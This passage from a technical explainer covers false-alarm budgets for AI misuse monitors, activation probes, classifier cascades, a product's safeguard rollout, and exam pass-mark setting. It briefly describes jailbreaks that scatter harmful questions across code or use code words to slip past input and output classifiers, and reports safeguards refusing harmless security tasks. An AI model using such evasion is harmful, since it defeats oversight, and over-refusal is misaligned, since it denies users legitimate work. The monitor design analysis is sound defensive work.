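Pieces of one conversation are rarely independent. If each of $n$ pieces has a probability $p$ of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is between $p$ and $np$ (or 1, if $np$ is larger), however the pieces depend on each other. It is $p$ if all the pieces set off false alarms together, and $np$ if no two ever do. For ten pieces at 5% each, the chance is between 5% and 50%.

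An operator who sets the rate per piece to $\alpha/n$ stays within budget whether or not the pieces are independent. For 100 windows, this raises the cut-off by only about 0.001 compared with the formula for independent pieces. But the cut-off is much too strict when scores within a conversation are strongly correlated. If the scores of the 100 windows had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, a cut-off of about 3.0 would be enough, and the monitor would catch a single harmful window about 30% of the time instead of 11%.

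Another way to limit the accumulation of false alarms is to require several flags in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) examines this rule for monitors that score every token. In the running example, requiring two consecutive flagged windows brings the cut-off for a 100-window conversation back down to about 2.33. Two harmful windows in a row both exceed that cut-off 32% of the time, whereas at least one of them exceeds the 3.72 cut-off for the maximum score 21% of the time. But the rule almost never catches a single harmful window. It also relies on false alarms being scattered, and a harmless passage about malware might well push several neighbouring windows over the cut-off.

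The mean doesn't accumulate false alarms in this way, but it has the opposite weakness. The next table compares three rules on conversations of 100 independent windows, with each rule's cut-off set to flag 1% of harmless conversations.

| Harmful windows in a row, of 100 | Mean | Maximum | Maximum of rolling means over 10 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 12% | about 2% |
| 10 | 57% | 70% | over 99% |
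| 30 | over 99% | 97% | over 99% |

The 12% is slightly higher than the 11% above because the other 99 windows sometimes set off the alarm by chance. Rolling means work best when the harmful passage is at least about as long as the averaging window, so an operator needs some idea of how long harmful passages are.

### Google DeepMind's long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested how their cyberattack probes handle very long prompts. They surrounded short requests with code from public repositories, which produced harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. For attacks, they put the harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository. They trained most probes only on shorter texts and used short prompts to set every probe's cut-off by their weighted error rule.

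| Probe | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear, EMA | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention, weighted average of all tokens | 0.3% | 0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads, maximum | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Attention, maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The first row shows dilution. A request of 900 tokens makes up 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so a mean over the whole prompt hardly changes when the request is harmful. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of tokens with a little weight each can still outweigh the few relevant ones.

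The MultiMax probe shows accumulation. It has 20 sets of learned weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. A long prompt gives each head far more tokens to choose from, so the total rises even when nothing is wrong. By the compounding formula, about 150 independent short prompts would produce the rise from 1.1% to 82.1%. The equivalent for the EMA probe is about 14 prompts. These figures are only illustrative, because the long prompts also contain a different kind of text.

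The 82.1% figure is extreme. A MultiMax probe with fewer heads flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and Kramár and colleagues report that probes in this family vary a lot with their random starting weights.

Accumulation is easier to correct with a cut-off than dilution is. An operator could raise the cut-off for long prompts and accept some missed attacks. But if dilution gives attacks and harmless prompts almost the same mean score, no cut-off can separate them.

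The rolling design limits both problems. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its attention weight. A harmful token competes for weight with only nine neighbours, however long the prompt is. A single odd token usually can't raise the score much by itself either, unless it has most of the weight in its window.

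Training with rolling windows also seems to have helped. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe this way but used plain maxima afterwards, it still flagged only 1.9% of long harmless prompts and missed 1.7% of long attacks. But for a probe with 20 heads, switching to plain maxima after training raised false alarms from 1.0% to 6.5%, so the rule used after training can matter too.

An attention probe trained directly on long prompts flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones and missed 1.3% of the attacks, but training cost 22 times as much.

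### Setting the cut-off on whole conversations

The compounding formula helps show how serious the problem is, but an operator with enough harmless conversations doesn't need it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method for monitors that score each step of an AI agent's work and predict whether the final result will be wrong. A false alarm here means flagging a run that would have succeeded.

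The operator records the highest score in each successful run and sets the cut-off from these maxima, using the same method and safety margin as for single harmless examples. Each maximum already reflects the length of its run and the dependence between its steps, so the operator doesn't have to model either.

Each run now counts as one example, so the minimum of 299 harmless examples for a 1% budget means 299 whole conversations.

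The guarantee also averages over conversations of different lengths. Suppose half of all harmless conversations have 10 windows and half have 1,000, and the window scores are independent. A cut-off that flags 1% of conversations overall would flag about 2% of the long ones and 0.02% of the short ones, so nearly all the false alarms would fall on people with long conversations. A separate cut-off for each range of lengths would be fairer, but an attacker could then add harmless text to a request to get the higher cut-off used for long conversations, which a harmful window is less likely to reach.

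Sadhuka and colleagues replace the maximum with the likelihood ratio of all the scores so far, which combines evidence across steps. If the operator knew the score distributions exactly, the chance of this ratio ever exceeding $1/\alpha$ in a successful run would be at most $\alpha$, however long the run. A cut-off of 100 would then limit false alarms to at most 1% of successful runs. In practice, they have to estimate the ratio, so they still set the cut-off from data. Across six data sets and three agents, their method detected more failing runs and controlled false alarms better than the alternatives they tried.

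This approach works less well when harm begins late. In the running example, each harmless window lowers the logarithm of the ratio by 3.125 on average, and each harmful one raises it by the same amount. After ten harmless windows, it would take about 12 harmful ones to reach a ratio of 100.

### One budget for requests and assistance

A conversation also contains different kinds of text. At Reflection AI, Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe that scores every token in users' conversations with the company's language model, Beam (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled most of them harmful or harmless. A chunk's score is its highest token score.

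Harmless requests and harmless assistance from the model have different score distributions, so a single cut-off would be stricter on one than on the other. But a target false-positive rate for whole traces, such as 5%, isn't enough to set two separate cut-offs, because many pairs would meet it. Some pairs would be strict on requests and lenient on assistance, and others the reverse.

Alfano and colleagues solve this in two steps. They first find a reference level for each role, the score at which 5% of harmless chunks in that role would raise an alarm. These levels are $b_r$ for requests and $b_a$ for assistance. They then subtract the relevant level from each chunk's score and take the highest result in the trace:

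$$m = \max_c \left(s_c - b_{\text{role}(c)}\right).$$

The alarm goes off if $m$ reaches an offset $\delta$, set so that at most 5% of harmless validation traces trigger it. The final cut-offs are $b_r+\delta$ and $b_a+\delta$. For example, reference levels of $b_r=2.0$ and $b_a=3.0$ with an offset of 0.5 give cut-offs of 2.5 and 3.5. A 1% budget requires repeating both steps with 1% in place of 5%.

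At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 10.5% of harmless request chunks and 10.9% of harmless assistance chunks in the test data, so the two roles stayed well balanced. Alfano and colleagues did not compare this method with others, so a different split might catch more misuse. Anthropic's team, by contrast, searched for the pair of input and output cut-offs that blocked the most jailbreaks.

The same procedure applied to language models, including Kimi K3, that rated each chunk from 0 to 100. A 1% budget on 3,846 harmless validation traces allows 38 false alarms. The probe raised all 38, but Kimi K3 raised only 23 because of ties among its whole-number scores.

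| | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 65.0% | 27.7% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful traces caught | 80.2% | 64.9% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 1.6% | 0.9% | 10.8% | 7.2% |

At the 1% setting, Kimi K3 raised slightly more false alarms than the probe on these new traces and still caught fewer harmful traces, so the unused budget doesn't explain its lower detection.

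At the 5% setting, the probe's catch rate is 20 percentage points higher than Kimi K3's for harmful chunks, but only 1.5 points higher for harmful traces. The larger gap on chunks matters little if a reviewer reads every flagged trace from start to finish, but a lot if a system tries to stop each harmful reply.

The probe also flags more chunks labelled harmless, mostly in traces that contain harm elsewhere. It flagged 21% of such chunks in those traces, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless traces. Alfano and colleagues read some of these false alarms and found that many looked harmful, so labelling errors may account for some of them.

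Their figures also show that fewer traces are flagged when false alarms cluster. The figures suggest that an entirely harmless trace has about 13 chunks on average. If all these traces had that length and false alarms occurred independently in 0.8% of chunks, about 10% of the traces would be flagged, but only 5.4% were. Each flagged harmless trace had about two false alarms on average. Differences in trace length probably also explain some of the gap.

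With the same 5% cut-offs, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of which had about a million tokens. Using those cut-offs in a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, it reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so attacks designed to evade it might succeed undetected more often.

### Alarms that come too late

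Counting a whole trace as caught doesn't show when the alarm went off. The test set of Alfano and colleagues had 2,828 harmful traces. The first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of them, before it in 279 and after it in 795, and 168 had no alarm. So the 94.1% of harmful traces counted as caught include 28% in which at least one harmful chunk had gone by before the first alarm.

De Negri and colleagues measured when their probes first raised an alarm relative to the start of a failure in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They set each cut-off so that at most 5% of healthy responses raised an alarm at any token. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began on two of the three models, and after it began on the third.

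AUROC for whole responses barely distinguished probes that fire early in a response from those that fire late. Even a rule that only checks whether a response has reached the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, because every repetitive response runs to the limit. That rule fires too late to stop the repetition.

The unit used in training also matters. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with either one label per trace or one label per chunk. The probes trained on trace labels were slightly better at telling harmful traces from harmless ones, but much worse at finding the harmful chunks.

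## Using several cut-offs and graded responses

An alarm can lead to a refusal, a switch to a weaker model, a check by a second classifier or a place in a reviewer's queue. Some of these responses burden a harmless user much more than others, so the cost rule sets a separate cut-off for each, even when the scores are the same.

### One score, several responses

In the running example, the best cut-off for refusing a request is 2.17 if one miss is as bad as 1,000 wrong refusals. Suppose the operator can also pass a request to a weaker model. For a harmless user this is a tenth as bad as a refusal, and for a harmful request it prevents 80% of the harm. With $p$ for the chance of harm and one wrong refusal as the unit of cost, the options compare as follows:

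| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer normally | $1{,}000p$ |
| Switch to the weaker model | $200p + 0.1(1-p)$ |
| Refuse | $1-p$ |

Answering and switching to the weaker model have the same expected loss when the odds of harm are 1 to 8,000, which happens at a score of 1.34. Switching and refusing have the same expected loss at odds of 1 to 222, or a score of 2.77. The operator should therefore switch models between 1.34 and 2.77 and refuse above that. About 9% of harmless requests then go to the weaker model and 0.3% are refused. In a million cases, the total loss equals that of about 34,000 wrong refusals, compared with 52,000 if the operator can only answer or refuse.

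The gain depends on how much weaker the other model is. If switching prevented only a tenth of the harm, it would not be the best response at any score.

Alarms that go to a human reviewer don't interrupt anyone, but they take up staff time. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic that helps reviewers decide where to start. After each of Claude's replies, a short instruction prompts the model to assess the conversation and give it a priority score for human review. At an FPR of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how much of all misuse the method catches. Even at an FPR of 1%, few review teams could read every alarm, so they need some way of ranking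 them.

### A middle range for doubtful cases

When a second check is available, the operator can use two cut-offs. Cases below the lower one pass, cases above the upper one trigger a refusal, and those in between go to the second check. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for a classifier with a "reject option", meaning that it may leave a case undecided.

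Let $C_D$ be the cost of deferring a case, and assume for now that the second check is always right. Passing the case has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$ and refusing it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$. Deferring is cheaper than both when

$$\frac{C_D}{C_M} < p < 1-\frac{C_D}{C_{FA}}.$$

In Chow's version, either error has a loss of 1 and a deferral has a loss of $C_D$, so the system defers when $p$ is between $C_D$ and $1-C_D$. If $C_D$ is 0.5 or more, this range disappears and a single cut-off is best.

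For monitors, misses and false alarms are rarely equally bad. The table uses the running example, which again treats a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Cost of one deferral, in false alarms | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off | Share of cases deferred | Harmful cases that pass unchecked, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 4.93 | 2.9% | 27 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 5.81 | 10.6% | 11 |
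| 0.01 | 0.33 | 6.77 | 37% | 1.5 |

The lower cut-off should be set lower when the second check takes fewer resources. The upper cut-off is so high that the monitor would almost never refuse a request by itself. Harm is so rare that even a user with a very high score has a good chance of being harmless, and a perfect second check would show whether they are.

Real second checks make mistakes, which changes the upper cut-off a lot. Suppose running the check is 0.01 times as bad as a false alarm, and the check catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, whatever the first score was. The best cut-offs are then 0.65 and 3.08. Above 3.08, the chance of harm is about 1% or more, and the risk that the second check will miss a harmful case outweighs the downside of a wrong refusal.

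Over a million cases, this arrangement produces a total loss equivalent to about 16,000 false alarms, compared with 52,000 for the first monitor alone and 30,000 for sending every case to the second check. A combination can therefore do better than either part alone, provided their mistakes are reasonably independent.

Doctors call the range between two such cut-offs a grey zone. One example comes from tests for BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain. Doctors commonly treat a level below 100 picograms per millilitre as evidence against heart failure and a level above about 400 as evidence for it, and they order further tests for patients in between.

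An operator can also set a grey zone using limits on error rates instead of costs. In the running example, the operator might want the lower cut-off to miss at most 5% of harmful cases and the upper one to have an FPR of at most 0.1%. The cut-offs would then be 0.86 and 3.09, and about a fifth of harmless cases would fall between them.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a cascade, in which one monitor decides which cases a second one checks. The system protects Claude models against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It replaces Anthropic's 2025 system, which scored inputs and outputs separately.

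Attackers had found two ways to get around scoring inputs and outputs separately. They could scatter a harmful question across harmless-looking computer code and have the model put it back together. They could also tell the model to use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the output looked harmless without the input. The new system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which scores the model's output together with the conversation that led to it.

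The team built the system in stages, starting with one exchange classifier for all traffic. They set its cut-off so that it refused 0.1% of the real ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. This classifier cost 50% more to run than the previous system.

They then put a smaller classifier in front of a newer exchange classifier. The larger one again had a cut-off that flagged 0.1% of WildChat when used by itself. The small one had a much lower cut-off, chosen to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. A low cut-off is reasonable here because an alarm only sends the exchange to the larger classifier and doesn't refuse anything. About 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier, but the small one had to process everything, so it accounted for about 77% of the total running cost.

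A linear probe solves this problem because it adds almost no computation. At the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a probe was almost as good as the larger classifier at stopping recorded jailbreaks, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The larger classifier's scores also agreed less closely with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's, so averaging them with the probe's scores worked better.

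The final system, which the team tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5, works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer.
2. If the probe's score exceeds a cut-off, the exchange goes to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two logits, $z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$, and refuses if the result is above a final cut-off.

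The probe has no cut-off above which it triggers a refusal by itself. But in the weighted sum, each extra point on the probe lowers the classifier score needed for a refusal by about 1.2 points, so a very high probe score can cause a refusal even when the classifier score would otherwise let the exchange pass.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored queries without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would end in a refusal.

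This flag rate counts both true and false alarms. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, as in the running example, at most 100 of the 500 flagged queries could be true alarms. If harmful queries were more common, most of the flags could be correct. The flag rate still limits the FPR, which would be only about 0.05% even if every flag were wrong.

The team also paid people to attack each version, and counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

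| System | Running cost, relative to the previous system | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Jailbreaks per 1,000 queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

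The clearest gain is in computation, which fell by a factor of more than 40 between the second row and the last. The final system refuses more queries than the two versions before it. Its lower jailbreak rate is based on a single success in 198,000 queries, which is also compatible with a true rate of 0.028 per 1,000. Even at the previous system's rate, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing no more than one success in that many queries. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the attackers' questions and rewards over the course of testing.

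### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues use both cut-offs in Google DeepMind's cascade for detecting cyberattacks. A prompt passes if its probe score is below the lower cut-off and counts as an attack if its score is above the upper one. Gemini classifies the rest.

They tried two ways of choosing the range. The simpler way is to defer every score within a fixed distance of the probe's ordinary cut-off. The other is to set the two cut-offs independently, which suits cases where one kind of error is worse than the other. In the running example, the best range for an imperfect second check runs from 0.65 to 3.08, while the best single cut-off is 2.17, which is closer to the upper end.

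The cascade that deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a version that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash had a lower error than Flash. Past a certain point, deferring more cases made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash when the probe's score was extreme.

The error bars are wide, however, and most of them overlap. Kramár and colleagues also used the test data to choose the best amount of deferral. They don't consider this a problem because they varied only one quantity, but the lowest point on such a curve tends to look a little better than it really is.

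Their cascade discards the probe's score once it defers a case to Gemini, since Gemini returns only a yes or no. The score could still help, because a prompt just below the upper cut-off is much more suspicious than one just above the lower cut-off. Anthropic's weighted sum keeps the probe's score, but it requires a second classifier that also outputs a usable score.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

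Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a cautious cut-off and a mild response. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers for four topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of frontier AI. For cybersecurity, a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a trained classifier, and the two together make the decision.

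In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went automatically to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal with a reason by default, and could opt in to automatic switching. App users can also turn switching off, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation and the user can rewrite it or send it to a less capable model.

Switching to another model annoys users less than refusing, which justifies a lower cut-off. It also limits what an attacker gains. In Anthropic's tests of hacking skills, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. On one test of building software exploits, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

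According to the system card, Anthropic put coverage before precision so that it could launch sooner. Security researchers immediately noticed the lower precision. SC Media reports that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that the model rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, and that security specialist Matt Suiche said a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

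Some criticism confused the flag rate with the FPR. A commentator quoted by SecurityBrief UK said Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. That figure probably comes from the share of sessions with at least one switch to the older model, which was under 5% at launch. Some of those sessions involved requests Anthropic meant to block. Most users never ask about security or biology, so the FPR among people who do could be far above 5%.

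One of the safeguards originally weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologized and replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

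Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be more robust, while an invisible one can have a narrower target and very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). By this reasoning, making the safeguard visible means accepting more false positives, at least at first. A spokesperson also told Goldman that users might see more of them as the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats.

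But a hidden false alarm is worse for the person it affects, who may rely on a weakened answer without knowing it. An operator who only counts false alarms would miss this harm.

### The safety margin

On 12 June, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's classifiers deliberately flag some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In terms of the cost rule, Anthropic chose a low cut-off because it considered a miss far worse than a false alarm.

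Shortly afterwards, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits for a security test | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
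| Benign | Debugging | Allow, with some false alarms |

A category gives only a request's approximate place in the ranking, but it lets the operator weigh mistakes differently. Blocking someone who is debugging code is a clear error, while blocking a professional who is developing an exploit is a deliberate trade-off in the policy. A single false positive rate wouldn't show this difference, and its value would depend on whether the professional's request counted as harmless.

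### Moving a cut-off and improving a classifier

Anthropic reduced the false alarms on biology questions in August. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related switches to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now usually reach Fable 5, while requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to an Opus model.

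An operator could get the same reduction just by raising the cut-off, but this would increase misses. In the running example, with a starting cut-off of 1.25, cutting false alarms by 85% lowers the FPR from 10.6% to 1.6%.

| Change | Cut-off | FPR | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 10.6% | 89% |
| Raise the cut-off | 2.15 | 1.6% | 64% |
| Improve the monitor, so that the mean harmful score rises from 2.5 to 3.4, and raise the cut-off | 2.15 | 1.6% | 89% |

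Raising the cut-off moves the operating point along the same ROC curve, which adds misses. A better monitor has a different curve, so it can avoid those extra misses. In the example, the better monitor raises the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.99.

Anthropic's update probably did more than raise a cut-off, since the company retrained the classifier and says it now distinguishes better between harmless and dual-use questions. But the company also changed the written rules, and its diagram shows the boundary moving to let more requests through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish catch rates from before and after the update. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% came from better discrimination and how much from a smaller safety margin.

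Retraining doesn't always reduce false alarms. The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic trained in June in response to the Amazon report blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The same distinction matters for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues), which compares its flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original 2025 system. One of the four systems the paper tested kept the old design of separate input and output classifiers, but used a cut-off that allowed only 0.1% refusals on WildChat. It flagged 0.073% of production queries. Most of the drop from 0.38% may therefore come from a stricter false-alarm budget, although the traffic and the training data may have differed too. The new design's main contribution was to keep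 refusals low with a small fraction of the compute.

Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. Anthropic still chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at hacking. Its classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to fire than Opus 5's.

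## How examination boards set pass marks

Anthropic's safety margin depends on a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Examination boards have turned expert judgements into cut-offs for decades, often with less data than a developer has. A developer can label some requests as harmful and look at their scores, but a board that licenses nurses has no list of candidates known to be competent enough. It also can't find out how the candidates who failed would have done the job, because they never got the licence.

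Examination boards ask a panel of experts how well a candidate must perform to pass, a process called standard setting. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, follow the researcher Michael Kane in separating two results of this process. The performance standard describes in words the lowest acceptable level of competence. The passing score, or pass mark, is the point on the test's scale that matches this description.

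A board could set its pass mark by failing a fixed share of candidates. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) gives the example of a pass mark one standard deviation below the average score. If scores are normally distributed, about 16% of candidates fail every year, however well prepared they are. By the 1970s most boards were moving to pass marks based on what candidates can do. A false-alarm budget resembles the older approach because it also fixes a share and doesn't specify how dangerous a case must be to raise an alarm.

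Early researchers assumed that a correct pass mark existed and that a panel's job was to estimate it. In 1978 Gene Glass called attempts to set standards "blatantly arbitrary". His opponents replied that judgements aren't necessarily capricious. According to Cizek, specialists increasingly gave up the idea of a correct answer but continued to set standards. Under his own definition, which borrows from the legal idea of due process, a pass mark is sound if the board properly followed a rational set of rules. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, also deny that there is a "true" pass mark for perfect judges to find. Boards therefore put a lot of work into the procedure.

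### How a panel works

Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges per panel. Reading and mathematics tests for six school grades need twelve panels. If each panel has 13 judges and meets for two days, the judges alone work a total of 312 days.

The judges should know both the subject and the candidates, but people who do often have a stake in the result. Margolis and colleagues explain that experienced practitioners may want a high pass mark because it keeps competitors out, while teachers may want a low one because their students' results reflect on their courses. Practitioners who qualified long ago may also have forgotten how much a beginner knows. One recommendation is to have equal numbers of experienced practitioners, recently qualified practitioners and educators on the panel.

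Before rating anything, the judges need a shared idea of the borderline candidate, whose skills are only just good enough to pass. Zieky and Perie place this candidate between the best person who should fail and the worst person who should pass. If the judges imagined a typical passing candidate instead, the pass mark would fail about half of the people who should pass.

Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *Setting Performance Standards*, advise boards to have a separate committee describe each level of performance in advance. A vague description gives the judges little help. If the description is very detailed, some candidates will pass without a skill it lists and others will fail despite having it, because the pass mark applies to the total score.

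The judges' training usually includes sitting the examination and practising on sample questions. They make their first ratings alone. They then see each other's ratings, and often how many real candidates answered each question correctly and how many would fail at the proposed pass mark. They discuss the differences and rate again.

Some specialists object that information about real candidates brings back the old relative standard. Zieky and Perie answer that nobody can judge what people should be able to do without some belief about what people can do. For example, no school would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes. Zieky and Perie would rather the judges use accurate figures than guesses.

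Discussion may push a group of judges that leans one way further in that direction. Cizek, citing a review by Anne Fitzpatrick, reports that this effect is stronger when judges see an extreme group average than when they see the full spread of opinions. Recording ratings privately reduces the effect.

The panel recommends a pass mark, which a licensing agency or education board then adopts, changes or rejects. It may change the mark because a candidate's score varies by chance, both from day to day and with the choice of questions. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 3 points and the panel recommends 74. A candidate whose true level is 74 then has a 50% chance of failing. Lowering the pass mark to 71 cuts that chance to 16%. But for a candidate whose true level is 68, it raises the chance of passing from 2% to 16%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on whether it is worse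 to fail someone who should pass or to pass someone who should fail. For airline pilots, Zieky and Perie consider the second error clearly worse.

### Angoff's method

Most licensing boards use a version of the method that William Angoff published in 1971. In the original version, each judge decides whether a borderline candidate would answer each question correctly. The number of yeses is that judge's pass mark.

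Angoff suggested a variation in a footnote, and it became the standard version. Each judge estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer correctly, or imagines 100 such candidates and estimates how many would. With $p_{ij}$ for judge $j$'s estimate on question $i$, and $J$ judges, the pass mark is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i} p_{ij}.$$

The method in the footnote keeps information that is lost when each judgment is reduced to yes or no. If a judge thinks a borderline candidate has a 70% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, the original method gives ten yeses and a pass mark of 10. Adding the probabilities gives 7, which is the score such a candidate would get on average.

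Cizek gives an example with 13 judges and ten questions. The table shows three judges' second-round ratings, in percent, and the average for the whole panel.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 7.8 |
| Judge 10 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 6.3 |
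| Judge 13 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 7.9 |
| All 13 judges | 88 | 81 | 75 | 72 | 72 | 70 | 71 | 72 | 70 | 67 | 7.4 |

The panel's pass mark is 73.8%, or 7.38 out of 10 questions. Scores are whole numbers, so candidates need 8 correct answers, which raises the requirement to 80%. On a test of 100 questions, rounding up would raise it only to 74%.

Judge 10 expects the least of a borderline candidate and so favours the lowest pass mark. This judge rated question 9 at 30 in the first round and 60 in the second. The judges' individual pass marks ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, while the average changed little, from 72.6% to 73.8%.

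The standard error of the panel's average, which estimates how much the average would vary between panels, falls from 1.9 to 1.3 percentage points after discussion. But the formula assumes that the judges are a random sample and rate independently. Judges who have discussed their ratings are no longer independent, so the average could vary between panels by more than the 1.3 points suggests.

A board can reduce the influence of an unusual judge by using the median, which is 75% here, or by leaving out the strictest and most lenient judges before averaging, which gives 74.4%. Zieky and Perie advise boards to announce any such exclusion before calculating the pass mark. Otherwise, the excluded judges may suspect that the board is discriminating against them.

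Angoff's method also works for essays. If an essay is worth 6 points, the judges estimate the average number of points that borderline candidates would get.

An older method, proposed by Leo Nedelsky in 1954, gives judges a more concrete task but works only with multiple-choice questions. The judge crosses out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognize as wrong, and the method assumes that the candidate guesses among the rest. If three answers remain, the chance of success is one in three. The chance cannot fall between one half and one, and judges are reluctant to say that a borderline candidate is certain to succeed. This may be why Nedelsky's method often produces lower pass marks than other methods.

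Angoff's judges have to imagine how a hypothetical person would answer every question, and researchers dispute how well they can do this.

### The bookmark method

In the bookmark method, which dates from the 1990s, each judge marks one point in a list of questions instead of estimating a separate probability for each question. The board orders the questions from easiest to hardest, using results from real candidates. Starting with the easiest, each judge decides whether a borderline candidate would be likely to answer each question correctly. "Likely" usually means a probability of at least 0.67, called the response probability. The judge places a bookmark before the first question where the answer is no, then checks that the later questions are also too hard.

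Converting the bookmark into a pass mark requires item response theory, a family of statistical models that put candidates' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest model, a candidate of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

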